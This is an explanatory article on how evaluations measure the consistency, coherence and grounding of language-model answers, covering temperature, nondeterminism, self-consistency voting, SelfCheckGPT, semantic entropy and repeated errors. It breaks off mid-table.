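# Anchored and unanchored AI outputs: how evaluations measure consistency, coherence and grounding in language models

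## What "diffuse" and "coherent" can mean when applied to a model's answers

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and it can produce different text from the same prompt. If a user asks it the same factual question ten times, the replies may agree, differ only in wording, or contradict each other. They may also conflict with the model's answers to related questions or with a document the user supplied. Researchers try to measure these differences because a user who sees only one reply can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

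In loose, everyday terms, an answer is "diffuse" if repeated runs produce several different meanings. It is "anchored" if something outside the single run, such as a source, evidence or a rule, determines it, and "unanchored" if nothing does. "Coherent" usually means that a model's answers are consistent with one another. Neither "diffuse intelligence" nor "unanchored output" is an established metric, and a search of the research literature found no paper that defines either phrase as one. Researchers instead measure narrower properties, most of them calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers.

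### From next-token scores to an answer distribution

A model builds text out of tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one step with a toy customer-support system that has only four candidate tokens. The model gives each candidate a raw score: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

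p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of candidate i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the top candidate instead of spreading across the others.

| Candidate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
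| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Entropy summarizes such a spread in one number, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measured in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. The distributions in the table's three temperature columns have entropies of about 0.69, 1.39 and 1.78 bits, compared with a maximum of 2 bits for four candidates.

The software then picks a token pseudo-randomly, in proportion to its probability. At temperature 1, the toy system would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the model scores the options for the next one, so a different draw early on can change everything after it. The answer distribution for a prompt gives each answer the total probability of all the texts that express it. Evaluators can seldom calculate these totals, because even 20 tokens from a vocabulary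 of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences, so they run the prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears.

When answers are very short, it is possible to recover the exact probability distribution over them. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) does this for models that must pick one of 30 integers. The base version of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, put its highest probability, 0.178, on 17. After instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, it put 0.993 on 15. No number is correct here, so the near-certainty cannot reflect knowledge. In the descriptive sense above, the tuned model's answer is hardly diffuse at all, but nothing outside the model anchors it.

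*D-Models and E-Models* (2026) comes closest to labelling a whole model "diffuse". It sorts models by how concentrated their token probabilities are. In D-models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the probabilities stay highly concentrated even when the task calls for a flat distribution. In E-models, they adjust to the task but are still more concentrated than it requires. These categories describe sampling behaviour and don't measure intelligence.

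### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

The softmax formula is undefined at temperature T = 0, so at that setting software skips random sampling and always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same text.

Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

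The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the chip splits up long sums, so one user's token scores shift slightly with the amount of other traffic. The shift matters only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*: in one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

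Explanations of the mechanism differ. Yuan and colleagues, like many others, point to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives identical results, and that the varying batch size changes the sums. Its own experiment supports this explanation. With low-level routines that fix the order of addition regardless of batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. These routines are slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) treats batch-dependent output as still a problem for anyone who relies on greedy decoding.

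How much hardware and batch size affect scores depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. AIME has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500, so a few changed answers alter the AIME score much more. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit brought the spread close to zero on both tests. The effect persists at higher temperatures, so variation between runs combines the model's own uncertainty with noise from the hardware.

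The Feynman texts also show why counting different texts is a poor way to count different answers. A measure that compared strings would register a disagreement at the 103rd token, but the answers don't conflict, because Queens is part of New York City. For this reason, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing their spread.

### One word, several definitions

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys research from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition of consistency. Authors tend to coin a definition that suits their task, use a very broad one, or give none. The resulting definitions are narrow, cover different aspects of behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. The survey sorts them into logical and informal definitions. Logical consistency includes giving opposite verdicts on opposite statements, or the same verdict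 on two statements that mean the same. Informal consistency includes making stable moral judgements across similar situations, or producing a summary that agrees with its source.

Evaluators also differ in whether they repeat an identical prompt or paraphrase it before comparing the outputs. Novikova and colleagues caution that repeating a prompt at a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

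Two definitions of consistency can give the same results opposite scores. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, defines consistency as the share of questions that a model gets right in all ten runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. A task that a system fails in all ten runs therefore scores 0 under the first definition and 1, the maximum, under the second. A task that it gets right in nine of ten runs scores 0 under the first and 0.64 under the second. Each formula suits its purpose, but readers need to know which one produced a "consistency score" to interpret it.

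"Self-consistency" has several meanings. It can refer to a voting method that samples many answers and returns the most common one, or to the degree of agreement among those samples. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the absence of contradictions in a model's reasoning, for instance when the model compares the positions of points on a line. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) groups its self-consistency tests into three categories and warns that a model can do very well in one category and be unstable in another.

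In psychology, "anchoring" has a meaning almost opposite to the descriptive one. It is the human tendency to stay close to a first number, which distorts later answers. People who have just seen a high figure give higher estimates, even if the figure is irrelevant. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) measures the same bias in language models as the shift of the expected answer towards a low or high number in the prompt, compared with a prompt that contains no such number.

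Other papers use the word for unrelated things. *The Metanym Game* (2026) calls a prompt "un-anchored" when the model must grade submissions without a reference submission to compare them with. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a technique for reducing copyright risk. *The Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory for Language Models* (2025) sets out a formal theory of "anchoring strength", about when examples in a prompt override a model's usual behavior.

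### One question put to every test

The words "diffuse" and "coherent" are contested, so it helps to ask instead what an evaluator wants to know. The table gives invented replies from one imaginary model to the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The right answer is 1869; digging began in 1859.

| Property | What the evaluator does | Invented replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement: does the answer recur? | Puts the question ten times | 1859, all ten times | Pass |
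| Stability under rewording | Asks "The Suez Canal opened in which year?" | 1869 | Fail |
| Logical consistency: does it fit the model's other answers? | Asks whether the canal opened before 1861 | Yes | Pass |
| Probabilistic coherence | Asks for the chance that it opened before 1861, and the chance that it opened in 1861 or later | 70% and 50% | Fail: the total is 120% |
| Preference coherence: do choices fit one ranking? | Offers three drafts of a reply, two at a time | A over B, B over C, A over C | Pass |
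| Grounding: does the answer rest on a source? | Supplies a passage with both dates and asks for the opening year | 1859, with a citation of the passage | Fail |
| Error pattern: is it wrong in the same way each time? | Compares the wrong replies among the original ten | 1859 every time | Systematic error |

The results in the table don't contradict each other. Repeating a prompt tests only that prompt, so ten identical replies don't show how the model will answer a paraphrase. The yes-or-no reply about 1861 follows correctly from the wrong date of 1859, so the two answers are logically consistent despite the mistake. A choice between drafts is neither true nor false, and an evaluator learns nothing about the canal from a consistent ranking of them.

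The last row concerns a difference that an accuracy score hides. A model that always returns the wrong year 1859 and a model that returns ten different wrong years in ten runs both score zero on the question. But a user who repeats the question will see that the second model's answers vary and have reason to doubt them, while the first model's repeated answer gives no sign of error. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between runs, captures this difference.

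### Consistency and grounding are not accuracy

An answer can be grounded in its source and still be wrong. If the supplied passage misprints the opening year, 1869, as 1896, a model that replies 1896 gives a grounded answer with the wrong year. An answer can also be correct but ungrounded, as when a model replies 1869 but cites a passage that never mentions the date.

In real tests too, a model can be consistent without being accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested several small models on medical questions written in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency scores of the group (0.845 to 0.888, depending on the dataset) and the lowest accuracy (33.0% to 43.5%). It chose the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 of 200 questions from one medical examination set. The paper concludes that consistency and accuracy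 are independent dimensions.

Agreement across runs is evidence of correctness, so the two are not independent. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token, with 20 runs per question. After controlling for model and dataset, each rise of 0.1 in agreement across runs multiplied the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.389, which would raise a 50% chance to about 58%. Agreement is still weak evidence in any single case, because 13.4% of the wrong results were highly concentrated both within and across runs, and nearly all of these were unanimous.

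### Scoring a model's confidence

Agreement among answers is only a clue that they are correct, so evaluators also check how well such clues, or a model's stated confidence, predict correctness. Three more terms are common in this work.

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of ln 9, about 2.20. The scale stretches the region near certainty, where 0.99 and 0.999 look alike as percentages but differ tenfold in odds. Statisticians also call log-odds the logit, whereas machine-learning papers use "logits" for the raw token scores that go into softmax.

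A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, it is calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident by 20 points if only 60 are. To measure calibration overall, Rabanser and colleagues sort answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to larger bins.

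AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1. It orders three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

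A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC. If it states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 (counting ties as half) because its confidence doesn't help a user identify which answers to distrust.

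## Agreement between repeated answers to the same question

The simplest way to test a model's answer is to ask the question again and compare the answers. This requires no answer key and often no access to the model's internals. Self-consistency voting uses the repeated answers to pick a better one, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use them to estimate how much to trust an answer.

All three methods assume that a model's answers vary more between runs when it is fabricating an answer than when it has learned one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentions Messi gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the model gives many occupations similar probabilities, so each run may produce a different one.

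Inferring what a model knows from how well its repeated answers agree can fail in two ways. The model may repeat a mistake, because training can instill a false answer as firmly as a true one. And when a question has many good answers, the model's answers may vary even if it knows the subject.

### Self-consistency voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting for problems that take several steps to solve. Their prompt opens with a few solved examples, which lead the model to write out its working before its answer. The software then samples m separate solutions instead of decoding greedily. It takes the final answer a_i from each solution, ignores the working, and returns the answer with the most votes:

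â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 when solution i ends in answer a, and 0 otherwise.

In one of their problems, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled solution, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern to be common because different correct methods lead to the same number, while different mistakes usually don't.

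Voting over repeated answers can only choose among answers that the model already produces. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 solutions raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much smaller model, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task that asks for the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with and without voting.

How much voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a single run is right 40% of the time. If the other 60% divides evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over 40 runs returns the right answer about 99% of the time. If all 60% goes to one wrong answer, the vote is right only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

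Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions. The share of solutions that agreed with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so they proposed low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain.

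Repeated answers can agree even when the reasoning behind them is wrong. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the largest Albany in the United States, PaLM-540B correctly answered no in one sampled solution, but the two population figures it compared were not quite right. The method also needs short answers that software can match exactly, so it doesn't work for biographies or summaries.

### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

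SelfCheckGPT extends the idea to longer text. A sentence is suspect if other passages the model writes on the same subject don't support it. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature zero, then 20 more on each subject at temperature 1. They marked all 1,908 sentences in the first 238 passages by hand and found that 27.0% were accurate, 33.1% contained some false information and 39.9% were entirely invented.

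They compared five ways of checking for support: sentence similarity, automatically generated quiz questions, word counts, a classifier that detects contradictions, and a direct question to a language model. In the last version, the model reads one sampled passage and judges whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all N samples:

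S(i) = (1/N) Σ_n x_i^n

If 4 of the 20 passages support a sentence, 15 don't and one reply is unclear, the score is 15.5/20, or 0.775.

Manakul and colleagues scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. Random flagging scores 72.96 out of 100, because about 73% of the sentences contain errors. The direct-question version scored 93.42, compared with 87.51 for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, it scored 53.19, against 29.72 for random flagging.

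Replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article raised the score on the harder task from 53.19 to 65.26. Agreement between the model's own answers therefore provided much, but not all, of the information that a reference text would give.

The direct-question version requires a lot of computation. Checking a typical passage of about eight sentences takes 20 extra passages and about 160 further prompts. Using four samples instead of 20 reduced the correlation between passage scores and human judgements only from 0.78 to 0.76. The contradiction classifier requires less computation and scored 92.50 on the main task. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later detector in the same line, includes a still simpler module that counts how often each word of the answer, or a near-synonym, occurs across the samples.

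### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses a single number, entropy, to measure how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94 nats (units based on natural logarithms, each about 1.44 bits). Counting the two Paris answers as one meaning, with probability 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

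In the first of the calculation's three steps, the software samples several answers to the same prompt. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1 as the answer to be judged.

Next, the software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier to judge this, and Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Both attached the question to each answer, because the word "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing. The software compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues found that the classifier agreed with hand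 labels in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

The software groups two answers together only if each entails the other, because a precise answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. But this rule can also separate correct answers that differ only in detail. For example, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 gave the year 1998 in one sample and the date 1 October 1998 in two others. The software put the year and the full date in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as suspect.

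In the last step, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and computes the entropy over groups:

P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the prompt and s is an answer. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well.

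Suppose a model answers the Suez Canal question ten times and gives 1869 seven times, 1859 twice and 1896 once. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats.

Ten identical answers score 0, and ten different ones score ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If the model had given the wrong year 1859 seven times and 1869 twice, the score would still be 0.80, because the formula doesn't account for which answer is true. A score of 0 also doesn't prove that the model has only one answer, because a model that gives a different answer in 10% of runs still produces ten identical answers about 35% of the time.

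Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten sampled answers contained on average 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, though counting the distinct meanings alone gave 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied paragraph, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and the count 0.66. The best sampling temperature was 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety to measure and higher ones made the answers worse.

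Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with six models on five datasets, which covered trivia, biology, mathematics and general knowledge. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

Researchers also adapted semantic entropy to biographies, testing it on 150 factual claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people. The software wrote questions to which a claim would be the answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. Regenerating the sentences and comparing them would not have worked, because one version might be about the person's family and the next about their career. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

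*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding. The paper keeps the measure but derives it from the established theory of uncertainty in classifiers, and reports that its own estimators work better on question answering.

### Which errors agreement can reveal

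Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, in one run and KRAS G12D in another. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this behaviour to training that rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance.

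The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data, systematic reasoning failures, and falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward. In those cases, the wrong answer can stay the same across samples. An error that recurs in every sample, called a self-consistent error, has a semantic entropy of 0.

How much this omission matters depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues take their results as a sign that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds. Their test counted every wrong answer, including stable ones that semantic entropy can't catch, and semantic entropy still beat a detector that could in principle catch both kinds. But that detector may have been weak. They also withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. A model is more likely to guess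 when it lacks the information it needs, so arbitrary errors may be more common in this test than in ordinary use.

### Newer models and cheaper signals

Generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single query, and comparing them adds little more. A probe takes less compute. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its next-token scores. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

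Another alternative is to show the model its sampled answers, ask whether the chosen one is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". This method scored 0.698 but improved with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues expected it to become more competitive.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared such signals on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The task was to decide whether the model should solve each mathematics problem or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two choices and averages the results.

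| Signal | What the model must generate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | Five answers | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 |
| Lowest token probability | One answer | 0.76 |
| Untrained signals from the question alone | No answer | 0.57 at most |
| Decision trained by reinforcement learning | About 151 tokens, no answer | 0.80 |

Using five answers gave almost no advantage over using one here. The trained decision, for which the model was rewarded whenever it judged its own ability correctly, did slightly better than both. The model made this decision without solving the problem first. In a separate comparison by Yang and colleagues, a probe on the question scored 0.71 and the trained decision scored 0.85.

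The scoring rule probably made the agreement measures look less predictive. Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. A model that gives one right answer and four different wrong ones counts as able to solve the problem, even though its answers hardly agree. The table shows how well each signal predicts whether a model can solve a problem at least once in five attempts, not whether a particular answer is correct.

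*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) did test individual answers, and the results were weaker. Four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 150 questions each, and the detectors used five samples per question. Agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.688 when the model evaluated its own answer. Semantic entropy did worse than guessing because it tended to give correct answers higher suspicion scores than incorrect ones.

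This reversal is hard to interpret because the study is small and the hallucination rate differed by a factor of 37 between its three subject areas. Pooling such different areas can distort a ranking, for instance if the area with the fewest errors also has the most varied phrasing. Still, the result is a reason to test a detector on the intended model and questions before relying on the 2024 figure of 0.790. Both 2026 evaluations used small open models, so they provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

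### When a question has many good answers

For the questions discussed so far, a good model would give the same answer every time. A user who asks for a poem or a list of business ideas wants varied replies, but semantic entropy would score ten different replies as high as ten different guesses at a date.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, proposes to judge variation by the aim of the task. The framework sorts tasks into four contexts:

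| Context | Aim | Preferred outputs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and reasoning | Alike | Hallucination |
| Interactional | Usefulness and novelty | Varied | Repetitive ideas |
| Societal | Fair representation of people | Varied | Erasure and stereotypes |
| Safety | Robust compliance with limits | Alike | Unsafe exceptions |

One request can call for both consistency and variety. If a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the medical facts and dosage warnings should stay the same on every run, but the range of treatments should be wide. A single score for the whole reply would not separate these two requirements.

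Dhingra's framework tolerates different wordings of the same result but treats divergence between lines of reasoning as a sign of unreliability. The second part is harder to accept, because voting works because the lines of reasoning diverge. When Wang and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable texts and so produces less varied solutions, UL2's accuracy on one set of algebra problems fell from 25.3% to 21.2% with ten solutions per problem. Divergence is therefore an advantage when software will compare the results, even though it is a fault when the user needs to rely on a single line of reasoning.

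The framework indicates whether outputs for each task should vary more or less, but not how much they should vary. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) try to supply that amount in *Generation space size*. They define a model's generation space as the set of outputs with different meanings that it could produce for a prompt, and compare its size with that of the set of acceptable outputs. Repetitive poems and varied wrong answers to a factual question are then both errors in the size of the generation space, which is too small for the poems and too large for the question.

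Nobody can count all the acceptable answers to a request for a poem, so Yu and colleagues built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other. For example, "Name a land animal" allows more answers than "What is the fastest land animal?" A measure is correct on a pair if it scores the more open prompt higher, and guessing would be correct half the time. Across five small models, semantic entropy was correct on 48% to 58% of the pairs. The best two measures, both variants of EigenScore, were correct on 59% to 75%.

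EigenScore converts each sampled answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how widely the vectors spread (the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix). It therefore measures how much the answers differ, whereas semantic entropy only registers whether two answers mean the same, which may explain the gap. Under semantic entropy, ten poems about the moon would probably all count as different in meaning, as would ten poems about anything, so both prompts would score near the maximum of 2.30 nats. The details of the calculation also matter, since EigenScore in its original form did no better than semantic entropy.

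The benchmark can't fully distinguish a bad measure from a bad model. If a model answers both prompts with the same animal, even a perfect measure of the spread of its answers will fail on that pair. Yu and colleagues assume that such errors are small enough to ignore, although they also report that models often misjudge how open a task is. Greater size did not fix this, as the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better than the 8-billion-parameter version on seven of eight measures.

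### How alike open-ended answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in answers to 100 open-ended queries taken from real users' chatbot logs. Each of 25 models answered every query 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers then converted the answers to vectors and averaged the similarity of all pairs of answers to the same query. In 79% of cases, the average was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. A sampling method designed to increase variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

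Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models returned the same sentence. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Collecting answers from several models therefore does not guarantee variety, and agreement between models is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between independent witnesses.

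Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a weak baseline for judging the 0.8 score because most of them answered different queries. Two descriptions of a phone case will share a subject and many words even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. A fairer comparison would be the similarity among 50 people's answers to the same query. The identical mottos and the metaphors about time are more direct evidence of repetition, though they are single examples.

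### What spread means without knowledge of the task

A semantic entropy of 2.30 nats across ten answers means that each answer had a different meaning, but it does not show whether the answers are good. If the prompt asked for the year the Suez Canal opened, at least nine are wrong, whereas if it asked for a metaphor, all ten may be good. A score of 0 is just as ambiguous because it could come from ten correct dates, ten copies of the same false date, or ten identical metaphors.

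Some prompts look factual but have more than one right answer. Dhingra gives the example of asking who was President of the United States in 2025, when both Joe Biden and Donald Trump held the office. A model that alternates between the two names would look as if it were guessing. Yu and colleagues found that one EigenScore variant was higher on average for ambiguous prompts than for clear ones in all five models, so it can help identify ambiguity. But a high value alone doesn't show whether the question is unclear or the model lacks the relevant information.

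Measuring the spread between runs can also miss variety within a reply. A model that lists the same five pain treatments in every run has an entropy of 0, even though each user sees five options. If the model instead recommends one of the five at random in each run, its entropy is high, but each user sees only one option.

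## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

Semantic entropy is 0, its lowest value, whenever all the sampled answers mean the same thing, even if they are all wrong. How often this misleads a user depends on how many of its errors a model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts such errors and tests several kinds of detector on them.

### Counting repeated errors

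Tan and colleagues recorded each model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature zero, and used another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to mark it right or wrong. A manual review disagreed with these marks in only 1 of 300 cases. For each wrong answer, the researchers sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5 and used mutual entailment to check whether all 16 meant the same. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 did, and as inconsistent, or scattered, if even one sample differed in meaning.

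The temperature affects which errors pass this test. Suppose a model chooses between two names at a single token and picks the wrong one 90% of the time at temperature 1. All 15 samples would then be wrong about 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the softmax formula raises the wrong name's probability to 98.8%, and all 15 samples would be wrong about 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent would therefore not repeat in every sample at temperature 1, the setting Farquhar and colleagues used.

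The count covered nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). They answered questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Scattered errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes but repeats a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, if a small model makes 30 scattered and 10 repeated errors per 100 questions and a large one makes 10 of each, the repeated share rises from 25% to 50%. Tan and colleagues did not test why repeated errors persist, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases that models acquire in later training as possible causes.

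### Why semantic entropy must fail on them

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. Both sets had the same number of right answers and the same number of errors, but one set's errors were all self-consistent and the other's were all scattered. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the set with scattered errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the set with self-consistent errors.

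This result occurs because AUROC counts a tie as half. A repeated error has an entropy of 0, and no right answer can score lower, so the error can at best tie. If 92 of 100 right answers are also unanimous and the other 8 vary a little, the repeated error ties with the 92 and scores lower than the other 8, which gives an AUROC of 0.46. Better sampling or grouping can't raise the AUROC above 0.5.

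Across four models and two datasets, the values for repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The two values above 0.5 probably arose because Tan and colleagues used 10 samples to compute the entropy and 15 to define the errors. If the two sets were drawn separately, a model could give the same wrong answer in all 15 samples but vary its answers in the other 10.

When a test includes both repeated and scattered errors, the overall AUROC is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by how common each kind is. With the Llama figures, it would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were repeated and 0.67 if half were. The average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy therefore depends partly on the mix of errors in their tests. If scattered errors make up a smaller share of the errors in larger models, the score will fall even if the method detects them as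 well as before.

### What other detectors lose

Every detector did worse on repeated errors, but semantic entropy's performance dropped much more than the others'. The last column averages the drop over all eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Scattered errors (Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ) | Repeated errors (same model and dataset) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
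| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

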